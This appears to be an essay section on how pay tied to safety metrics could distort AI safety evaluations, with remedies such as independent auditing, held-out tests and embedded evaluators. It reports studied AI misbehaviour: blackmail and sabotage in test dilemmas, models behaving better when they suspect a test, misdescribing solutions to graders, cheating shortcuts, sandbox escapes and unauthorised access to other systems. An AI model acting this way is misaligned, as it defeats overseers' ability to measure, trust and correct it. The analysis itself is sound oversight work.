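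There is some evidence that AI developers already resist easy improvements to their safety metrics. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had deliberately left certain known problems alone, including one involving whistleblowing, because it hadn't done enough work to understand their causes. Its staff could probably have trained the behaviour away and reported a better result. But they were committed people and, as far as anyone outside knows, nobody's pay depended on the result. If a bonus had depended on it, the same restraint would have cost them money.

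Commitment also protects better against lying than against wishful thinking. A researcher who believes that a model is safe will tend to see a failed test as a fault in the test. Some may think the world is better off if their own relatively careful employer stays ahead of its rivals, which gives even an idealist a reason to hope for a pass. Product managers and the engineers who train the model also affect its score, and they may care more about the release date than safety researchers do.

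There is less direct evidence from AI developers for this premise than for the other three. But a company could quickly make it true by introducing a bonus tied to safety metrics.

### How much staff control the result

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a developer choosing how to get a flattering score. When Meta released the model in April 2025, critics accused it of gaming benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Platformer's *Meta's Llama drama* described the company as "seemingly caught gaming a key benchmark" as Meta defended itself against claims that it had taught the model to the test. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, different from the one it released, on a popular site where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models.

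Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models for ..." (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*).

A developer can mislead people without publishing a false score by combining results from different versions of a model. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 65 and 78. If the developer publishes 80 and 78 side by side, each score is real, but neither version achieved both. A developer could do the same with safety metrics by reporting the refusal rate for dangerous requests from a cautious version and the helpfulness score from a permissive one.

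LeCun wasn't a neutral witness, since he was about to start his own company and was critical of Meta's AI operation. Llama 4's benchmarks also measured ability, not safety, and it is unclear from these accounts what the team stood to gain. Still, the accounts make it hard to argue that staff at a leading developer have no discretion over the results they report.

The simplest choice is how many times to run a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 6% of the situations that a test covers, and the developer won't release it if the measured rate is above 5%. The test has 200 cases, so the model passes with 10 misbehaviours or fewer. On average it will have 12, but chance moves the total up and down. The probability of a pass is

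Σ C(200, *k*) × 0.06^*k* × 0.94^(200 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 10,

which is 34.1%. The model therefore passes about one run in three even though it breaks the rule. If the tester runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the probability becomes 1 − (1 − 0.341)⁵, or 87.5%. The score that the tester reports will average about 4.1%, comfortably inside the limit.

| What happens | Chance of a pass |
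|---|---|
| One run | 34.1% |
| Best of two runs | 56.5% |
| Best of three runs | 71.3% |
| Best of five runs | 87.5% |
| All five runs counted together | about 10% |
| One run, with up to two failures dismissed as errors | 57.6% |
| One run, after real work cuts misbehaviour to 4% | 82.0% |

Rerunning the test four times raises the chance of a pass more than making the model a third safer does. An honest tester would pool all 1,000 cases from the five runs, and the model would then pass only about one time in ten.

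These figures assume independent runs. If the 200 situations stay the same and the model reacts to each in nearly the same way every time, reruns will vary less, and the tester would have to change the situations or their wording to get a different result.

A tester can inflate results without intending to. Software tests often fail for technical reasons, such as a server crashing halfway through, and rerunning them is normal. A tester who looks hard for a technical fault after every fail, and never after a pass, will end up reporting something close to the best of several runs.

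Dismissing failures is just as easy. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark for cheating. An automatic grader flagged some runs as cheating, but peralice skimmed them and thought the grader had a bug. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, quoting slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. A tester with a bonus for low cheating counts would have had a reason to stop after the first look. In the invented example, dismissing two such cases would raise the chance of a pass from 34% to 58%.

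Staff also have to decide what a result near a limit means. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress in AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a plausible range from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic concluded that the new model had not crossed the threshold, and thezvi accused it of "motivated grasping at straws". A day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models. There is no sign that anyone's pay depended on the disputed judgement, but so wide a range would make it easier for staff with money at stake to argue that a limit had not been crossed.

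The main protection at this stage is that colleagues can inspect the raw results, which is a serious objection to the comparison with factories. An injury that a worker hides at home leaves no record, whereas a test of an AI model usually leaves a complete transcript. Hundreds of colleagues may have the skill to read it or rerun the test, and they can use AI to search far more transcripts than any person could read. In Hong and colleagues' research on bonuses, staff mostly neglected quality where nobody could trace the fault to them. Outsiders noticed the problem with Llama 4's results almost immediately after its release, because anyone could try the model.

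The token leaderboards suggest that access to logs is not enough to prevent gaming. Meta's engineers could view each other's AI logs, and Gergely was told that anyone who checked would find the waste "painfully clear". People inflated their totals anyway, presumably because it was nobody's job to check. At Shopify, the head of engineering talked to the heaviest users about what they were doing, and Gergely thinks this would have exposed most padding. This account comes partly from the executive who ran the scheme, but it fits the difference between the two companies.

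Selective reporting is also harder to spot than a false record. A colleague who reads all 200 transcripts from the best of five runs will find nothing wrong. The evidence is in the other four runs, which the colleague can check only if they know those runs exist.

### Improving the score without reducing the risk

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether a safety score can improve without safety itself improving. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model with a strong goal has a chance to achieve it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, which cut the rate to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics cut the rate to about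 3%, and nearly three times as much training data cut it to about 1%.

The problem had almost disappeared on that test. But training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

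Anthropic had already trained one of its products, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on invented dilemmas of this kind. The model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of risky situations, and a safety test represents a twentieth of the risky situations it will meet in use. If training cuts the rate to 3% in the situations the test represents and changes nothing else, the test score improves by 86%, but the overall rate falls from 22% to 21.05%, an improvement of about 4%.

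An AI developer can get a misleading safety score from people doing their jobs, which is the main difference from the older cases. At the nuclear plants somebody had to misclassify the injuries, and in the invented factory the crew had to neglect the boiler. At an AI developer, an engineer might see a model commit blackmail in a test, write training examples that discourage blackmail, run the test again and truthfully report that the rate has fallen to 1%. Finding a fault, fixing it and checking the repair is good engineering practice, and it works for a leaking pipe because the leak is the fault. But a model that commits blackmail in a story may have a much broader fault, and the training can remove the symptom the test measures without fixing that fault. The contractors in Texarkana who taught pupils the answers to a test did something similar, but they could hardly have thought they were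 improving the pupils' general education.

Anthropic warned in its April report that a developer can produce the same effect as training on test cases by repeatedly adjusting the training and checking each change against the same evaluations, a practice it calls "Goodharting". The company said it had built no near-copies of its alignment evaluations for use in training, and it judged the risk for Mythos Preview to be low.

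Anthropic also admitted that, because of a technical error, the software that assigned rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes. Developers can read this reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers, and Anthropic generally avoids rewarding a model for how the reasoning looks. Otherwise the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it was about to do. The same error affected two earlier models, and Anthropic didn't know how much difference it had made.

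Kutasov and colleagues also found a better kind of training, which used examples of an AI giving thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. This improved the test score as much as the largest set of imitation dilemmas did, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and produced the best overall result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. So a lower misbehaviour rate may well reflect a safer model. But both kinds of training lead to much the same score, so a bonus tied to the score would pay the same for either. Anthropic's April report says its remedies for blackmail took several months to develop. A manager with a quarterly target would be tempted to use imitation dilemmas, which are the obvious first thing to try.

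*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with the models' general ability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Models have changed a great deal since then, and a newer problem is that greater ability can help a model detect that it is being tested.

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) reports that in some cases the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model can score well this way without finding the information as intended, and without anyone at the company acting improperly.

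Recognising a test matters more when the test measures safety, because a model may behave better in situations it identifies as tests. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both flagged suspected tests in their output more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

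A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers therefore used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced one of its choices. They found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company doesn't say how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the scores.

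A small experiment by peralice suggests that the effect can be large. In a test that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added an opening sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The work took a few days and used only this test, and peralice calls it very tentative.

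If those rates applied more widely, a score could improve while the model's behaviour in real use stayed the same. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% of the time when it does. If it recognises half of the test cases, its measured rate is 20.5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is 9.7%. The company would report that it had more than halved cheating, but the model would still cheat 34% of the time in real use.

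Something like this may have happened on peralice's benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. Yet peralice had the impression that the two models lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about equally often.

The reported improvements may still be real. In a test where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Recognition is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but nobody outside the company can say how much it does explain.

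The strongest answer to these problems is to change the tests often. Engineers can't train a model towards situations that nobody has written yet, and testing it on new cases should show whether it learned a general lesson or a narrow one. AI developers have an advantage over factories and hospitals, which can't regularly change the kinds of injury or death they measure. Anthropic has also tried to make its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real transcripts from inside the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

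Changing the tests frequently should stop most direct training on them. It does less to stop a model recognising that it is being tested, because the model can learn what tests in general look like and may recognise a new one as easily as an old one. Anthropic accepts that its measures of recognition are imperfect and may miss some of it. New tests also make it harder to know whether a lower score means a safer model or an easier test. If the person who chooses the new cases has a bonus that depends on the result, they still have an incentive to game it. A developer can avoid this by giving the choice to somebody else and keeping the cases away from the people who train the model.

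### How late the truth comes out

In some ways AI developers should discover safety problems sooner than factories do. The boiler in the invented factory could be dangerous for decades before it exploded. If a model does something seriously wrong once in a million conversations, a test with 200 cases has about a 0.02% chance of catching it. But if the model has ten million conversations a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day, and a user may complain within hours.

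This works for harm that is fairly common and easy to notice, but not for behaviour that appears only when a model has a rare opportunity, such as access to a system it is supposed to leave alone, or for models that a company uses only internally. The most worrying behaviour Anthropic saw in an early version of Mythos Preview came up when its own staff tried the model on complex work, and its evaluations weren't the main source of the warning.

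Developers can also overlook events that have already happened. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left them online. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

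As far as anyone knows, nobody had hidden it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic first pass to select 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and found no other cases as serious. But if the company had paid a bonus in July for an incident-free January, it might have relied on a false count. A wider search could have raised the number of known incidents but not lowered it, so a manager with a bonus for a low count would have had a good reason not to order one. Wells Fargo's executives paused their search for misconduct when the number of dismissals worried them.

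The best reason to expect the truth to come out anyway is that developers publish so much. Anthropic discloses in its reports the error in its training, the incident it missed and the failure of its own training methods. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi criticises the August 2026 report at length but, after initial scepticism about such reports, now credits the company with revealing alarming things that it didn't have to disclose. Publication also lets outsiders find weaknesses that the company played down, as cheema and peralice did within days of a release. Network Rail's workers had no comparable practice of publication, and Edison's false figures lasted for years.

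Outside experts can also review a report before it comes out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing, and that none of the reviewers' conclusions changed.

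Still, a published report contains only what its authors know and choose to include. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report, so they would have had no obvious way to discover an unreported test run. Thezvi's praise depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst. Thezvi also objects to how readily the report dismisses Goodhart's law, because a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage it even if it never trains on the test.

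Publication can add to the pressure to game a metric. China's government published each province's deaths beside its ceiling, and the reported totals still bunched just below the limit. Anthropic's staff have been able to publish embarrassing findings partly because, as far as outsiders can tell, doing so didn't cost them a bonus. If a company tied pay to the published scores, the same people would lose money by reporting bad results candidly.

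### Whether people would leave

Sales targets probably increased staff turnover at Wells Fargo, though they may not have caused most of it. There is even less evidence about how targets affect turnover at AI developers. No developer is known to have dismissed anyone for missing a safety target, and none publishes turnover figures for its safety staff.

Gaming itself seems to have had consequences after Llama 4. LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports a wave of departures from the AI division. The departures can't be attributed to the benchmarks alone, because the model had also disappointed many users and Meta was reorganising its AI work. LeCun left to start a company.

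Some of the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 explained their reasons in public:

- Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on how to control highly capable AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He moved to Anthropic and later contributed to the research by Kutasov and colleagues.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful.
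- Miles Brundage, who advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for such AI, wanted more independence and more freedom to publish.

All three described disagreements about priorities, resources, trust and freedom to speak, and none blamed a safety target or a bonus. Three people who chose to explain themselves are not a fair sample of everyone who left, and stated reasons can be incomplete. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing valuable stock.

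Their reasons suggest how a badly designed target could still drive people out. A researcher who joined to make AI safer may well conclude that the company has the wrong priorities if colleagues earn bonuses for training a model to pass a test. Committed staff would then be the most likely to leave, and they are the people the company would be relying on to keep its numbers honest and accurate. But staff with a lot of unvested stock lose money by leaving, so some may stay and keep quiet. An unchanged turnover rate would therefore be poor evidence that a target was doing no harm.

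## Keeping measurement honest

A company that relies on committed staff to keep its numbers accurate loses that protection when they resign. A more reliable approach is to make false numbers hard to produce, or to ensure that nobody has much to gain from them.

### Letting somebody else measure

In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who accurately reported high emissions risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

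About half the factories, picked at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their chimneys, when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, like the death counts of Chinese provinces. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was really over.

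Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. This drop matters more than the better reports because it shows that honest measurement can change the outcome being measured.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It also did nothing about pollutants that nobody measured, and a factory could still run its filters only when it expected a visit.

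An AI developer could have a second team, under a manager who gains nothing from a release, rerun a random share of its safety evaluations. Suppose a tester gains £5,000 from a false pass and would lose £25,000 if a rerun exposed it. If reruns always exposed false results, checking more than one in five evaluations would make cheating lose the tester money on average. But a single rerun proves little, because two honest runs of a 200-case test on a model that misbehaves 5% of the time can easily differ by four percentage points. The second team would therefore have to look for testers whose results were usually better than the reruns.

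### Letting a machine measure

Chinese local governments used to report their own air pollution against targets that the central government had set and tied to incentives (Guojun He, *Technology as a tool for governance*, VoxDev, 2020). The central government then introduced automatic monitors, on different dates in different cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues made 654 comparisons of the figures just before and just after each switch.

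When cities switched on their monitors, reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. Actual pollution is unlikely to have risen that much in a day, so the earlier figures had probably been too low. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about 26% of the pollution. An earlier version of the research by Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

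People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch. Greenstone and colleagues take this as a sign that the old figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

Automatic air monitors stop officials from altering readings after they are taken, but officials can still interfere with the air that reaches the monitors. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton into the monitors to filter the air, and a court jailed them in 2017.

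An AI developer could have its testing software record every run of a safety evaluation in a log that the testing team can't edit. A colleague could then see that a passing score was the best of five runs. The log wouldn't show whether engineers had trained the model on similar cases, or whether a tester had first tried the model informally and chosen situations where it behaved well.

### Rewarding people who report problems

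Independent measurement covers only what someone has thought to measure. Staff often know about other hazards, and a bonus for a low count gives them a reason to keep quiet.

American aviation gives people a reason to report their mistakes rather than hide them. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, because few pilots would admit mistakes to the body that can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension for it, even if the regulator learns of it some other way.

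This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the regulator has found in violation during the previous five years. It therefore removes a motive for hiding honest mistakes but gives people who cheat deliberately no reason to confess. The number of accidents the system has prevented is hard to estimate because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

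Voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often something goes wrong. Suppose staff notice 50 problems a year and report 20% of them, or 10. If protecting staff who report raises the share to 80%, and better safety work halves the number of problems, the company will receive 20 reports. A manager who treats a low count as a sign of safety would think that safety had got worse.

Staff can also game a quota for reports. They can split one fault into three reports or send in trivial ones, as the Network Rail unit did with its pile of needles. Padding can also keep reviewers from seeing the serious reports. A reviewer who has time to read 40 reports a month and receives 40, including 12 serious ones, will see all 12. If a quota raises the total to 120 without adding any serious reports, a random 40 will include only about four serious ones. A company would do better to reward individual reports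 that lead to a repair, and have people outside the product team decide which ones qualify.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists misconduct that staff can report, such as bypassing security controls, failing to keep legally required records, or disclosing confidential information to outsiders without permission. Such a policy helps staff report wrongdoing, but aviation's system also helps them admit honest mistakes. An equivalent at an AI developer might let an engineer who had accidentally trained a model on test cases report it within ten days, with no effect on their rating.

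How a company treats staff who share information probably matters more than its written policy. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside investigation of the company. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi thinks they could make other staff more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

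### Changing the reward

**Team pay.** A company can pay a whole team for a good safety result, so that no one is rewarded for neglecting a colleague's part of the work. But this doesn't deter cheating if one person can decide the result. A tester who quietly reruns a failed evaluation until it passes wins the bonus for 20 colleagues, who are unlikely to object. At Edison, group bonuses gave workers a reason to hide injuries to protect each other's pay. If testers and product engineers share a bonus, the testers also gain when the product passes.

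**Delayed pay.** If a false score has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, a company that delays the bonus by one year has a 10% chance of discovering it before paying. A five-year delay raises the chance to 41%. But employees dislike waiting, and one who values money 10% less for each year of delay would need to be promised nearly £17,000 in five years to give up £10,000 now.

Delaying bonuses works less well if people stop looking for faults. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and users then stop discovering its faults. Everyone waiting for a bonus also has a reason to hope that nobody reopens the old tests.

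**Recovering past bonuses.** After its sales scandal, Wells Fargo took back or cancelled more than $180 million of executives' pay. Recovery can remove the profit from gaming even after the company has paid out, but it depends on someone proving what happened. At Wells Fargo, the proof came only after years of misconduct.

The power to take back pay can also be used to silence people. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign agreements or risk losing their stock. The agreements banned them from criticizing the company for life and from mentioning the ban. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it had removed such clauses in May 2024. A safer rule would let a company take back pay only for proven misreporting, and would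 leave the decision to someone other than the managers whose figures are in dispute.

A panel could read a sample of test transcripts and judge how carefully a tester chose the cases, recorded the failures and followed them up. If pay depended on that judgement, the tester would earn as much for a well-documented fail as for a pass. This gives staff a reason to do work that no metric covers, as supervisors' judgements did at Lincoln Electric. But a panel may favour friends or be misled by a polished presentation, and its members must not receive a bonus that depends on the test result.

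Paying staff a flat salary removes the direct financial motive to game safety metrics, but it leaves the pressure of rankings and the fear of dismissal, as at Network Rail. It also gives up any real effort that a bonus would have produced.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Staff who own stock can lose money when a failed test stops a release, even if no bonus depends on safety. *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* (Scholl, 2024) proposes removing this conflict of interest by paying risk evaluators in cash instead of stock.

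One commenter on the proposal described an argument for paying evaluators in equity. If evaluators own as much stock as their colleagues, a warning costs them money, so others may take it more seriously. Evaluators who are paid like everyone else may also seem less like a rival group, so colleagues might be more willing to accept a decision that costs the company a lot. The commenter still favoured cash, given the situation at AI companies.

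Another participant replied that a company should act on an estimate of risk, ideally according to rules set beforehand, and that its risk management is already broken if its response depends on how loyal the evaluators seem or how much money they lost by speaking. The first commenter agreed but didn't expect AI companies to have an ideal system. They disagree partly about whether warnings fail because evaluators hesitate to give them, in which case cash helps, or because managers ignore them, in which case equity might help.

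Replacing equity with cash would cost far less if it applied only to the staff who evaluate risk. A participant estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI developers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity for a thousand people would take roughly $600 million a year in cash. Others pointed out that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. For 50 evaluators earning $850,000 each, the extra cash would come to about $28 million a year.

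Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder, because executives and researchers outside the testing team also influence whether a model is released. A special pay scheme might also discourage people from moving into or out of evaluation. One participant wanted all technical and policy staff to give up profit-linked equity, and suggested a "windfall" stock that would pay out only if AI safely improved the world. Somebody would have to judge whether that had happened, probably many years later.

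Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until they proved a danger, and then give them a huge prize. This would exclude good people with no other income, and anyone desperate for money would be easier to influence. It would also reward finding dangers but not correctly reporting that a model was safe.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of stock would keep their pay from falling with the share price. They could still want to please a manager, and any stock they earned in an earlier job at the company would still tie their wealth to its share price.

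### Tests that nobody has trained for

A held-out test uses cases that the developer keeps away from the people and the training process being evaluated. Comparing its results with those of a known test can reveal that a model has learned the known test's cases more than the behavior they were meant to measure.

Suppose a developer gives an old model and its successor both tests, each with 2,000 cases, and finds these rates of misbehaviour:

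| | Known test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 22% |
| New model | 4% | 12% |
| Improvement | 16 points | 10 points |

The new model does 8 points worse on the held-out test than on the known test, but the old model also did 2 points worse, so the held-out cases may be slightly harder. The other 6 points suggest that some of the improvement applies only to the known test. The new model still seems safer, because it did 10 points better than the old model on cases its engineers had never seen.

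If all the results are independent, the margin of error on the 6-point gap is about 3 points either way. With only 200 cases in each test, it would be nearly 10 points, and chance could easily explain the gap. Small held-out tests can therefore catch little besides blatant cheating.

A held-out test can also become less reliable if a developer uses it too often. Suppose engineers submit 20 versions of a model, all of which misbehave in 5% of cases, to a secret test with 200 cases. If they keep the version with the lowest measured rate of misbehavior, that rate will average about 2.4%. The improvement is due to luck, even though nobody has seen the test questions. Limiting the number of submissions, or using new cases for the final version, would prevent this.

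Test questions are also hard to keep secret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the nonprofit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are meant to be impossible to find on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Keeping questions off the internet stops a model from learning the answers from ordinary training data. But if the developer runs the test on its own computers, its records will contain the questions, and engineers could train the next model on them. To prevent this, an outside organisation would have to run the test itself or retire the questions afterwards.

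Changing the test makes results harder to compare over time. Suppose last year's model misbehaved in 9% of cases on last year's test, and this year's model misbehaves in 6% on a new one. If the developer runs last year's model on the new test and gets 7%, two points of the three-point drop came from an easier test and one from a better model. This check requires the developer to keep old models available and pay for extra testing. It can also mislead if the new model is better at recognising when it is being tested, and using a held-out test doesn't prevent that.

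### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams use their own methods to test early versions of its models, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies, where they could examine training records as well as finished models.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six people from METR had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally protected communications or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent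 chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic worried the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic said it would generally try to share the design where a risk assessment really needed it.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

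OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The terms differ:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader assessment.
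- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, and will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the pilot's terms and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

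In September, Altman had promised access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive. Assessors can't read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the Apollo team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

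The rule about conversations could be a serious weakness. Many of the people who told investigators about hidden injuries at Network Rail had come forward through a confidential telephone line. An OpenAI employee who wanted to tell Apollo about an unreported failed test might have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. Even then, Apollo couldn't publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, though it could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

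The arrangements at both companies differ from the reformed audits in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat experiment | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | Chance | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who paid | A central pool | METR's donors | METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI |
| Random repeat checks | Yes | None announced | None announced |

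METR most resembles the reformed Gujarat system in how it is funded. It takes no money from AI companies and relies on individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the old Gujarat system, because Anthropic chose the evaluator and is paying it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The company's conditions for evaluators include financial independence, which is hard to reconcile with its payments to Accenture.

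Even unpaid assessors may want to stay on good terms with the company so that it invites them back. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Some assessors could also have commercial interests. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down.

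According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but the quickest fix for a high rate of misbehaviour may be to train the model on situations like those in the assessor's test. The assessor should therefore retest the model on fresh cases and publish the original result alongside the new one.

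Independent investigators are of limited use if they don't have enough time. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the complaint about relying on AI agents for the analysis comes from the researchers themselves.

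AI developers could copy more of the Gujarat system by paying into a common fund that assigned evaluators at random and had a second team repeat part of each assessment. Random assignment would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, because few organisations can do the work and companies worry about evaluators carrying secrets to competitors. Repeat checks would need only one more team with the same access. But the law required Gujarat's factories to submit to audits, and a regulator received the results and could punish the factories. An AI company that dislikes an assessor's findings can decline to renew the agreement when it ends.
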